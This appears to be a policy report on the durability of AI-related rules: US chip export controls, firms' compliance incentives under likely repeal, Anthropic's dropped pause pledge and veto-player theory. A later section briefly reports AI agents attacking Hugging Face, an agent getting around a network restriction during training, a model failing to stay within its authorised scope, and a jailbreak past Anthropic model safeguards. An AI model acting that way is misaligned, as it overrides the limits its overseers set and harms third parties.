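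A review policy sets the default answer to export license applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each one. Commerce can open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold or the Act.

The main threshold uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

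Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. The general limit for China is 4,800.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the usual procedures for rule-making and judicial review, so they lack most of the protection against quick reversal that other agency rules have. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter. In practice, a president can change chip policy almost as easily as he can change an executive order.

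### Biden's three rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to Nvidia's best AI chips. The first threshold combined computing power with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with lower-specification versions for China, the A800 and H800, according to Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation*. These chips exchanged data more slowly but kept most of the computing power. A year later, in October 2023, Commerce dropped the data-speed test, adopted total processing performance (TPP), and added a measure of computing power per unit of chip area. These changes brought both products under the controls.

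The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The rule largely exempted close allies, kept China shut out, and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. It also covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Commerce never enforced the rule, but it stayed in the regulations for eighteen months until the department formally rescinded it in November 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports.

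### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the 2023 limits. Its TPP is only about 2,400, but it has fast memory, which helps a company run a finished model for many users. The threshold did not cover memory speed. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. The administration reversed itself in July, and Nvidia was to give the government 15% of the revenue.

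On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Commerce formalized the decision in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, and may not reduce production capacity for those customers. Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

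The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. These laws did not prevent the deal, but they led the government to collect its 25% as a tariff. The chips therefore have to pass through American territory on their way to China, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

### How many chips arrived

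For months, permission to sell led to almost no sales. In February, Nvidia said it had a licence for small amounts but had earned nothing from it (The Straits Times, *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*). By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy, but they held back after guidance from Beijing. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

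Later that summer ByteDance and Tencent each took delivery of about 10,000 chips. They and Alibaba had approval in January to buy more than 400,000. China's planning agency had set up its own system for approving each purchase and made the companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. During 2026, Beijing limited H200 deliveries more than Washington did.

Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from the H200 and related licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said that it was no longer shipping them to China and gave no reason. Financial Express relays a Reuters figure of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with the reported revenue, because $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 80,000 chips at around $31,000 each, the price implied by Business Today's figures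 for an alleged smuggling operation.

The November rule on remote access closed another route, in which Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres that the earlier rules did not cover. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce released it on 16 November, put it into effect three days later and invited public comments until January 2027.

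At the start of December 2026, American companies could still get a licence to sell the H200 to China, but Beijing was restricting purchases and Nvidia had stopped shipping.

| Measure | Administration | Start | End | Duration by early December 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chip controls | Biden | October 2022 | In force, as amended | Just over 4 years | Tighter |
| Revised thresholds | Biden | October 2023 | In force, as amended | Just over 3 years | Tighter |
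| AI Diffusion Rule | Biden | January 2025 | Abandoned May 2025 | 4 months, never enforced | Tighter |
| H20 licence requirement | Trump | April 2025 | Relaxed July 2025 | 3 months | Tighter |
| Non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Trump | May 2025 | Formal repeal November 2026 | 18 months | Looser |
| H20 sales for 15% of revenue | Trump | July 2025 | Overtaken by the H200 decision | 5 months | Looser |
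| H200 sales for a 25% share | Trump | December 2025 | In force | 12 months | Looser |
| Controls on two Anthropic models | Trump | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 days | Tighter |
| Remote-access rule | Trump | November 2026 | In force | Under a month | Tighter |

### The investigations

Congress began questioning Nvidia in public after press reports about its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect the former executive of passing information to Beijing, which China denies, and federal investigators are examining whether Megaspeed smuggled chips. Two House committees questioned Huang for more than eleven hours on 1 December. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman,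 *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang maintains that Nvidia never knowingly sold to companies that diverted its chips (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

The number of smuggled chips could be large. The Chinese company Litong allegedly helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, according to Business Today. If that is right, one smuggling network supplied about twelve times as many chips as ByteDance and Tencent received in the first legal H200 deliveries. A change in the licensing rules does not affect smuggled chips.

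The committees are also looking at the government. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faces growing questions about his department's oversight of chip sales, which he had pushed to relax. According to *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Faces Senate Scrutiny Amid Security and Personal Controversies* (2026), a summary by the aggregator Head Topics, Lutnick agreed to testify on 17 December but then asked for a closed session.

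### What continued under both presidents

Trump kept the 2022 and 2023 controls and the licence requirement. His H200 decision excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, so both administrations followed the principle that China should not get the best American hardware. The November rule repealed the Diffusion Rule but also restored part of it, since the five countries that now need licences had all faced limits under Biden's version.

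"Not the best" is a relative standard, so each new generation of chips makes an older but still powerful one available for sale. Biden's thresholds set an absolute level, and the H200 is more than three times above it. Trump left that level in the regulations but changed the policy for reviewing license applications, so a comparison of only the 2024 and 2026 thresholds would miss the largest loosening of the period.

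General thresholds have lasted for years, while most decisions about one chip or one company have lasted for months or days.

### Turnover, bargaining and lobbying

A change of party explains one of these reversals well. The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule within four months of taking office, before the rule had any effect, much as it had revoked Biden's AI order. But Nvidia had also campaigned against the rule, so even this reversal was not purely partisan.

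The other changes came from a single administration, and the main division was not between the parties. In January 2026 the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to restrict chip exports over the objections of the Republican White House (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The cabinet is also split. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led criticism of Lutnick's enforcement.

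Bargaining with China and pressure from Nvidia could each explain the decisions to loosen controls. Lutnick linked the H20 decision of July 2025 to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and the H200 announcement came after Trump met President Xi Jinping. Huang was lobbying for both decisions at the time, and Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits him with helping to win them. Because both pressures favored looser controls, the timing of the decisions cannot show which mattered more.

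Industry pressure, trade bargaining and security concerns can be told apart as explanations when they point to different decisions. The H20 ban of April 2025 hurt Nvidia and came during a tariff fight with Beijing, so it looks like a bargaining move or a security measure. Industry pressure better explains the fate of the Gain AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before foreign ones. The proposal had supporters in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it, and The Business Times reported that it was dropped from the final defence bill for 2026 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump.

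Neither pressure explains the remote-access rule, which hurts Nvidia and which Commerce issued on the day Trump left to meet Xi. Huang's resignation four days earlier can't have produced the rule, because Nvidia had warned investors about the proposal in July. According to The Vanguard USA, Commerce said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The officials who wanted tighter controls seem to have prevailed over the department that normally writes them.

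The date of the next election is therefore a poor guide for forecasting chip policy. Since 2025, summits with China, cabinet disputes and the Nvidia chief executive's access to the president have been better guides. Huang returned to Nvidia at Trump's request eleven days after resigning.

### Why loosening is harder to undo than tightening

The government can grant a licence it previously refused, but once Nvidia has delivered chips to China under a licence, a later government that reverses the policy has no practical way to get them back.

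Suppose, with invented numbers, that China buys 100,000 chips in any year when the US allows sales and none in other years, and that each chip stays useful for five years. If the US alternates each year between allowing and banning sales, China has 200,000 working chips after four years, whether or not a ban is then in force. The supply depends on in how many recent years the US allowed sales, so China can have many chips even when the current rule is strict.

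Even a short relaxation of export controls can matter. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in a few weeks. Tom's Hardware compares a cluster of that size to the systems behind the GPT-4 generation of models, although American laboratories now use clusters at least ten times as large.

Refusing to license sales has lasting effects too. Huang argues that banning all sales pushes China to build its own industry (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026), and a licence granted later might not win back customers who have switched to Huawei. He told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replies that China is determined to develop its own chips anyway, and that selling it American ones gives it "a big boost" in the meantime.

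Some evidence suggests that Chinese chips are not yet an adequate substitute for Nvidia's. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder said he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. DeepSeek also tried repeatedly to train a model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's. Over the next few years, then, Chinese developers can't easily replace the chips they are refused, and the US can't easily take back any that are delivered. Huang's argument could prove stronger over a decade, but it is hard to test because Beijing was already subsidising Nvidia's rivals.

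Renting out computing power is easier to reverse than selling chips, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. The November rule takes advantage of this by covering some chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later starts providing restricted access needs new authorisation, even if its chips arrived lawfully. An American government that wanted to trade with China but keep the option of stopping could prefer rentals to sales.

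### The restriction on Anthropic's models

The same discretion extends beyond chips, as the June 2026 directive controlling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, so the directive could cover Anthropic's own foreign-national employees.

The government acted after a trusted partner reported a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that separated Fable from the more dangerous Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said that other publicly available models had similar ones. After about two weeks of talks, Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos to selected organisations. It lifted the controls altogether a few days later.

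Commerce restricted two named models from one company, without setting a capability threshold that would have covered competitors. Such quick action is useful if a newly released model turns out to be dangerous. But if Anthropic was right about the other models, the restriction did little to reduce the risk, and companies could not tell from it what would trigger the next one.

### Bills that would take decisions away from the president

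The AI Overwatch Act is the most direct attempt in Congress to limit this discretion. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsors it, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, are promoting it in the Senate. The version that Mast's committee approved in January would require a licence for chips above one performance threshold and prohibit exports of chips above a higher threshold to countries of concern. It would also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. The bill would revoke existing licences and halt sales until the administration submitted a strategy for AI exports, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*.

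The thresholds would constrain a president much more than the joint resolution would, because only a new law could raise them. A joint resolution goes to the president for signature like an ordinary bill, and a president who has approved a sale will usually veto a resolution against it. Mast modeled his proposal on arms sales, which already follow this procedure. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. A review period would still give Congress notice of a sale and time to object in public.

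Fixed thresholds have a different weakness, which is that companies can design chips to fit beneath them. Nvidia did this with the 2022 limit, which had to be revised after a year, and then used a gap in the 2023 version to sell the H20. If only Congress could close such gaps, they might stay open for years. A law could avoid this by letting Commerce tighten a limit alone but requiring a vote of Congress to loosen it. This would make sense because delivered chips are harder to take back than a refused licence is to reverse, though it would also make an excessive restriction hard to correct if Huang turned out to be right about Huawei.

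Three other bills address gaps in the controls. The Chip Security Act would make companies track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion. Nvidia has already said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment for China. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit power over rented computing. The November rule reaches rentals indirectly, by controlling the chips, so the bill would give that policy a firmer legal basis.

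Supporters want to attach these measures to the annual defence bill, which Trump would find hard to veto. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of them pass as high as 65%. His group campaigns on the issue, so the estimate may be generous. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying in September to remove or soften the provisions, and the Gain AI Act was dropped from the previous year's bill despite similar support. But Republican leaders have a reason to act before Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Nvidia now says it is open to some limits.

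Even a statutory threshold would depend on Commerce to investigate smugglers and inspect data centres. The Business Times notes that both parties consider Commerce's export bureau short of experts. A president who disliked the new law could leave that shortage in place.

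## Predicting how companies respond to expected reversal, and whether their own promises last longer

Companies often have to decide how much to spend on obeying a rule before they know how long the government will keep it. Exporters of advanced US chips, for example, have faced eight major rule changes since October 2022. If companies respond by waiting, a rule does little even while it is in force, so the case against governments as stewards of AI safety depends heavily on how companies behave.

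### A model of the decision

Suppose a government has passed a rule but won't start enforcing it for a year or two. A company can comply now at a cost of $K$, or ignore the rule and risk a penalty of $F$. It pays the penalty only if the rule survives until enforcement begins, which has a chance of $s$, and the regulator then penalises it, which has a chance of $p$. Complying is cheaper when

$$K < s \times p \times F.$$

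The figures in this model are invented. Suppose complying costs $K$ = 20 million dollars, and a company that doesn't comply has a probability $p$ = 0.5 of being fined $F$ = 60 million dollars if the rule survives. If the rule were certain to survive, the expected penalty would be 30 million dollars, so the company would comply. Once the probability of survival, $s$, falls below 20/30, or about 0.67, complying is no longer worthwhile. A chance of repeal above one in three therefore makes it cheaper not to comply, even though the fine is three times the cost of complying.

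Survival may also depend on what the other companies do. A company that has already paid to comply has less reason to want repeal, and may want its competitors to bear the same cost. A government will also find it easier to postpone a rule if hardly anyone is ready for it. Let $x$ be the share of companies that comply, and suppose that

$$s = 0.5 + 0.4x.$$

If nobody complies, $s$ is 0.5 and the expected penalty is 15 million dollars. Each company saves money by waiting, so they all keep waiting. If everybody complies, $s$ is 0.9 and the expected penalty is 27 million dollars, so each company is better off complying. Complying becomes the better choice once $s$ passes 0.67, which happens when about 42% of companies comply. Two countries could therefore pass the same rule with the same fine and get opposite results, if companies in only one of them expected the others to comply.

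A government can keep companies from waiting by making compliance worthwhile even when $s$ is 0.5. In this example, it could raise the fine above 80 million dollars, raise the chance of a penalty above 0.67, or reduce the cost of compliance below 15 million dollars, perhaps by publishing clear guidance.

The model so far treats the decision as final, but a company can usually wait and comply later. Suppose that rushing to comply after the next election would cost 26 million dollars. If the rule survives, the company will pay this, because it is less than the expected penalty of 30 million. Waiting then costs $26s$ million on average, which is less than the 20 million cost of complying now whenever $s$ is below 0.77. So at $s = 0.7$ the company waits, even though it intends to comply if the rule survives.

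### Telling the responses apart

Waiting is one of several ways a company can respond to a rule that may not last, and outsiders could easily mistake most of these responses for something else.

| Response | What an outsider would see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Little spending before an election or court ruling, then a rush | The regulator hasn't published its guidance |
| Minimal compliance | Written policies but little monitoring | Most companies write the policy first |
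| Lobbying for repeal | Open letters and trade association campaigns | The rule is badly drafted |
| Refusing a voluntary code | The company's name is missing from the list | The code demands more than the law does |
| Continuing to comply after repeal | The same practices as before | The practice is cheap or useful anyway |

Lobbying makes most sense when companies share the cost. In the case where everybody complies and $s$ is 0.9, suppose a campaign costing 5 million dollars would lower $s$ to 0.6, reducing the expected penalty for ignoring the rule to 18 million. A company that paid for the whole campaign and ignored the rule would expect to pay 23 million in total, more than the 20 million it costs to comply. If ten companies split the bill, each would expect to pay 18.5 million.

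A company might also break a rule partly to weaken it, which is one form of strategic noncompliance. This would make no sense for a small company, but frontier AI has only a handful of large ones. Suppose a company makes up a quarter of its industry, and others making up a fifth already comply. If the large company joins them, the complying share $x$ is 0.45 and $s$ is 0.68. The expected penalty is then 20.4 million dollars, so a company that ignored its own influence would comply. But by refusing, the large company lowers $s$ to 0.58 and its own expected penalty to 17.4 million. No good public evidence shows that an AI company has done this, and proving it would probably require internal documents.

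It is easy to see that a company has refused to sign a voluntary code, but hard to tell why. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company that expected the Act to be weakened would have done the same.

Companies may keep complying with a repealed rule if another government or a court could require the same thing. At $s = 0.5$, the company in the model expects a penalty of 15 million dollars at home. If a foreign regulator and possible lawsuits add 6 million in expected costs, complying becomes the cheaper choice again.

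### Wind farms and solar plants

The best evidence on how companies respond to unstable rules comes from the electricity industry, because power plants are expensive and last for decades. Many US states have adopted renewable portfolio standards, which require electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. The economist Kira Fabrizio studied why similar standards led to much more construction in some states than in others.

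Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. Fabrizio used these repeals to measure how far investors trusted a state to keep its promises, since a state that had repealed restructuring might also go back on its renewable energy standard. Using data on new plants from 1990 to 2010, she compared how much investment rose after states adopted a standard in those that had repealed restructuring and those that had not.

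*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), a presentation of an early version of the work, reports that new renewable capacity grew much more in states without a repeal. In those states, it rose from an average of 28 megawatts a year before the standard to 204 afterwards, an increase of 176. In states with a repeal, it rose from 45 to 108, an increase of 63. After Fabrizio controlled for electricity prices, population and other influences, standards had a detectable effect only in states without a repeal. The published article, *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013), found an effect in the same direction.

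A second result from the presentation helps show that distrust of the state was the cause. Companies in repeal states invested less to meet demand created by their own state's standard, but they responded just as readily to demand from the surrounding region. Uncertainty about their own state's policy mattered less when other states' rules also created customers.

The sample includes only 26 yearly observations from repeal states after a standard took effect. Fabrizio checked whether the repeal states had different renewable standards, or differed in some other way that would affect investment, and found that they didn't. She expects uncertainty to matter most when an investment is long-lived, costly to move and worth little without the policy. A wind farm fits that description better than an AI model-testing team, which a company can reassign within weeks. Secure data centres and years-long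 research on oversight are more like the wind farm.

Holburn (2012) compares two places with early renewable targets. Texas had far surpassed its 2015 target by 2010, while Ontario had barely reached half of its 2010 target. He sees this as supporting his argument about regulatory risk. But with only two cases, it is hard to rule out other causes, such as the strong winds in western Texas.

Uncertainty can also make companies hurry. The US tax credit for wind power had short terms, and Congress repeatedly let it come close to expiring before renewing it. Chen finds that investors rushed to build before the expected expiry dates, and estimates that one lapse cut the chance of renewal they perceived to 30%. This differs from Fabrizio's result because companies hurry to claim a benefit they expect to lose, but wait when they expect a burden to be lifted.

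AI developers could face the same incentive to hurry. Under the EU's amended AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A company that expects the duties to take effect therefore has a reason to release products before December 2027.

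### Australia's carbon price

Australia charged large emitters 23 Australian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide from July 2012 and abolished the scheme in July 2014, according to slides by the economist Frank Jotzo. The opposition had promised repeal before the scheme began, so companies knew about the risk from the start.

For *The CCEP Australia Carbon Pricing Survey 2012*, Jotzo (2012) approached about 230 experts in the month before the carbon price took effect, and 76 replied. Of these, 32 worked for large emitters that together produced about half of the emissions the scheme covered. Among all respondents, 40% expected repeal by the end of 2016, but 79% expected Australia to have a carbon price in 2020. On average, they expected the price to fall to about 10 dollars in the middle of the decade and recover to 22 dollars by 2025.

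Over half of the staff at emitters, which had to pay the carbon price, expected it to be repealed, compared with a quarter of those in finance. Even so, 69% of the emitters' staff said their companies had already cut emissions, or invested in cutting them, in anticipation of a carbon price, and 84% expected their companies to do so within three years.

This only appears to contradict the model. Companies acted despite roughly even odds of repeal because they had to pay for each tonne from the first day, so they could not avoid the cost by waiting for an uncertain enforcement date. A measure that paid for itself within eighteen months was worth taking even if the scheme lasted only two years, but a new power station that needed fifteen years to recover its cost was much riskier. Many respondents also expected a later government to bring back the price after a repeal.

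The survey did not ask how much the companies had done, so the 69% could mainly reflect cheap improvements. Jotzo warned that different expectations could lead some companies to cut emissions much more than others. He didn't claim the sample was representative, and respondents may have exaggerated their employer's efforts. Jotzo, Jordan and Fabian later described the uncertainty as profound in a journal article, *Policy Uncertainty about Australia's Carbon Price*.

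The experts were also too confident that carbon pricing would last. Jotzo thought repeal would probably require a rare type of election that Australia had held only six times. The next government repealed it without one, and by 2020 no government with a comparable carbon price had replaced that government. Companies act on how likely they think a policy is to survive, and their estimates may be much too high or too low.

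Investors' doubts about climate policy lasted for years after the repeal. The Australian investors' group IGCC (2024) says policy uncertainty had been a key barrier to investment since its surveys began but had "fallen dramatically" by 2023. Governments can apparently regain investors' trust, but it may take most of a decade.

### Preparation for the AI Act

The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties should be a good test of whether AI companies wait, but there is too little evidence so far to tell.

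Companies were poorly prepared for the AI Act even before the delay. The employment law firm Littler surveyed more than 400 lawyers, personnel managers and executives in Europe for its *2025 European Employer Survey Report* (2025). Only 18% said their organisations were very prepared for the Act, and 20% said they were not prepared at all, the same share as in 2024. Since little had changed in a year, expectations of a delay in late 2025 can't explain most of the lack of preparation.

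Some of these employers may have been doing only the minimum to comply. Among those at least somewhat prepared, 51% had reviewed or updated their AI policies, but only 34% had audited their use of AI or assessed its risks. But only eight of the 27 EU countries had named their AI regulators by August 2025, so many companies didn't know which regulator they would answer to.

In January 2026, *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the proposed postponement was slowing investment in compliance. This is the most direct evidence that companies were waiting, but it is a journalist's account and doesn't measure how much spending fell. Bertuzzi also reported experts' advice that companies might still gain by preparing early.

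A survey by Ethisphere (2026), a company that sells compliance services, points the other way. The company surveyed 134 mostly large organisations in June and July 2026, around the time the delay became law. Only 2% named regulatory uncertainty as the main obstacle to responsible use of AI in their compliance departments, while many more were worried about inaccurate output and confidential data. Yet only 11% felt very prepared to answer questions about that use from a regulator, auditor or board member. Although 85% had a written AI policy, only 32% monitored or audited how staff used AI.

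Ethisphere asked what was holding back the use of AI, though, and a company can adopt AI while postponing compliance with the Act. Its 11% also isn't comparable with Littler's 18%, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Neither survey followed the same companies from before the delay to after it.

Late guidance is at least as plausible an explanation for companies' poor preparation as expected repeal. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained in summer 2026 that the main guidelines for the Act's transparency duties had only just appeared, leaving companies effectively no time to prepare. Bitkom's members would benefit from looser rules, but the EU itself gave late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

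Customers may keep companies complying when regulators don't. Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, argues that many AI suppliers outside the EU will first have to prove compliance to a business customer. If a large customer won't buy without the documents, the supplier loses money by waiting, whatever happens to the law. Sharma founded a company in the field, and his argument is not yet supported by data on what customers ask for.

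A better study would compare two kinds of spending at the same companies. The EU postponed the high-risk duties but kept most of the transparency duties on schedule. If companies were waiting because of the delay, spending on the high-risk duties should have fallen after the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, while spending on the transparency duties stayed steady. This comparison would help separate the effect of the delay from that of a general shortage of money or staff.

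Evidence about frontier developers is even weaker, because these surveys mostly cover companies that use AI to manage staff or other business, and few of those companies train large models. A developer deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions on security faces different costs from a bank deciding whether to audit its hiring software.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies also make their own safety promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each level would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as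 saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. It had lasted 889 days, about twice as long as Biden's executive order on AI.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, capability levels had turned out to be hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so Anthropic did not expect governments to make its competitors take similar steps. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

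Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It removed the promise because it expected that keeping it would become too burdensome, much as a government might abandon a policy before the burden arrives.

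The argument resembles the compliance model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pause costs a company 100 million dollars if none of its competitors pause and 10 million if all of them do. If $x$ is the share of competitors that pause, the cost is $100 - 90x$ million. A company that values the reduction in risk at 40 million will pause only if it expects more than two-thirds of its competitors to pause. If every company expects the others to continue, none pauses, even though all would prefer a general pause.

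This supports Anthropic's view that a lone pause could be a mistake, but it also shows what was lost when Anthropic withdrew its promise. A public promise can raise $x$ by making other companies more willing to follow, and withdrawing one can lower it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic responds with commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are keeping to them too, which requires being able to check what competitors do.

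People disagree about how firm the original pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. A comment on the post's LessWrong version quotes an earlier explanation of such commitments, which said that a developer would delay "if needed". The commenter thought it would be strange if that meant delaying only when everyone else did too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi concludes that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, though he prefers an open withdrawal to quietly breaking the promise later.

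Some of the policy stayed the same. Anthropic activated its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, and in the current version it promises to maintain or improve them. It could maintain these safeguards without cooperation from anyone else. It also added regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and a published roadmap of safety goals. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress. The July 2026 policy was the ninth version in less than three years, and the fourth revision since February. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but a promise in the current version may not be in the next one.

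### OpenAI and the pauses of 2026

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment publicly. By early 2026, before the incidents of that summer, both companies had therefore left themselves room to respond to competitors.

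OpenAI and Anthropic then both paused some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in another training run got around a network restriction, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause on training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, six months after dropping its pledge.

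Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so these decisions are evidence that a company can act cautiously without a firm promise or a legal order. But most of the pauses followed incidents outside the companies' control, when journalists and politicians were already asking questions, so they are weaker evidence that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong, which was the purpose of Anthropic's original pledge. The companies also decided when it was safe to resume.

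### Whether companies are steadier than governments

On this record, companies do not look clearly steadier than governments. Anthropic's pledge outlasted Biden's order, but one comparison can't establish a general rate. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have kept to their timetable, while both leading developers have loosened the conditions under which they would stop. A company has no elections, and the same executives can pursue a policy for many years, but they can also drop it whenever a competitor gets ahead.

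The two kinds of instability have different warning signs. A forecaster should look at elections, the president's priorities and pressure from industry to judge whether a government rule will last. For a company's promise, it is more useful to ask how much keeping it would disadvantage the company if competitors did nothing, and whether that disadvantage is growing. Promises of outside audits, such as those in the White House Accord, will be tested when an auditor objects to a profitable release.

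Company promises are also a poor backup for government rules if both fail for the same reason. Suppose a rule and a promise each have a 40% chance of ending within four years. The chance that both end is 16% if the risks are independent, but 40% if the promise always ends when the rule does. The risks seem to be linked, since Anthropic gave the political climate as one of its reasons for dropping the pledge.

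## Comparing how well technology rules last in different political systems

A company deciding whether to wait for a rule's repeal needs to know how easily the political system allows repeal. A theory in political science makes fairly definite predictions about this for the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China. Most AI rules are too new to test the theory, but rules on telephones, nuclear power and personal data are old enough to do so.

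### Veto players on a scale from 0 to 10

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) explains policy stability in terms of veto players, who must all agree before a policy can change. Some are institutions, such as a president or a legislative chamber, and others are the parties in a governing coalition. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) predicts that policy will be stable in both the United States and Italy, despite their different constitutions and party systems, because each has several veto players.

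Suppose a country's rule on testing AI models can be anywhere from 0 (no duties) to 10 (very strict). The rule is at 3, and three veto players prefer 2, 5 and 8. Each accepts a change only if it brings the rule closer to the value that player prefers. The player at 2 would accept anything between 1 and 3, the player at 5 anything between 3 and 7, and the player at 8 anything above 3. No new value is acceptable to all three, so the rule stays at 3.

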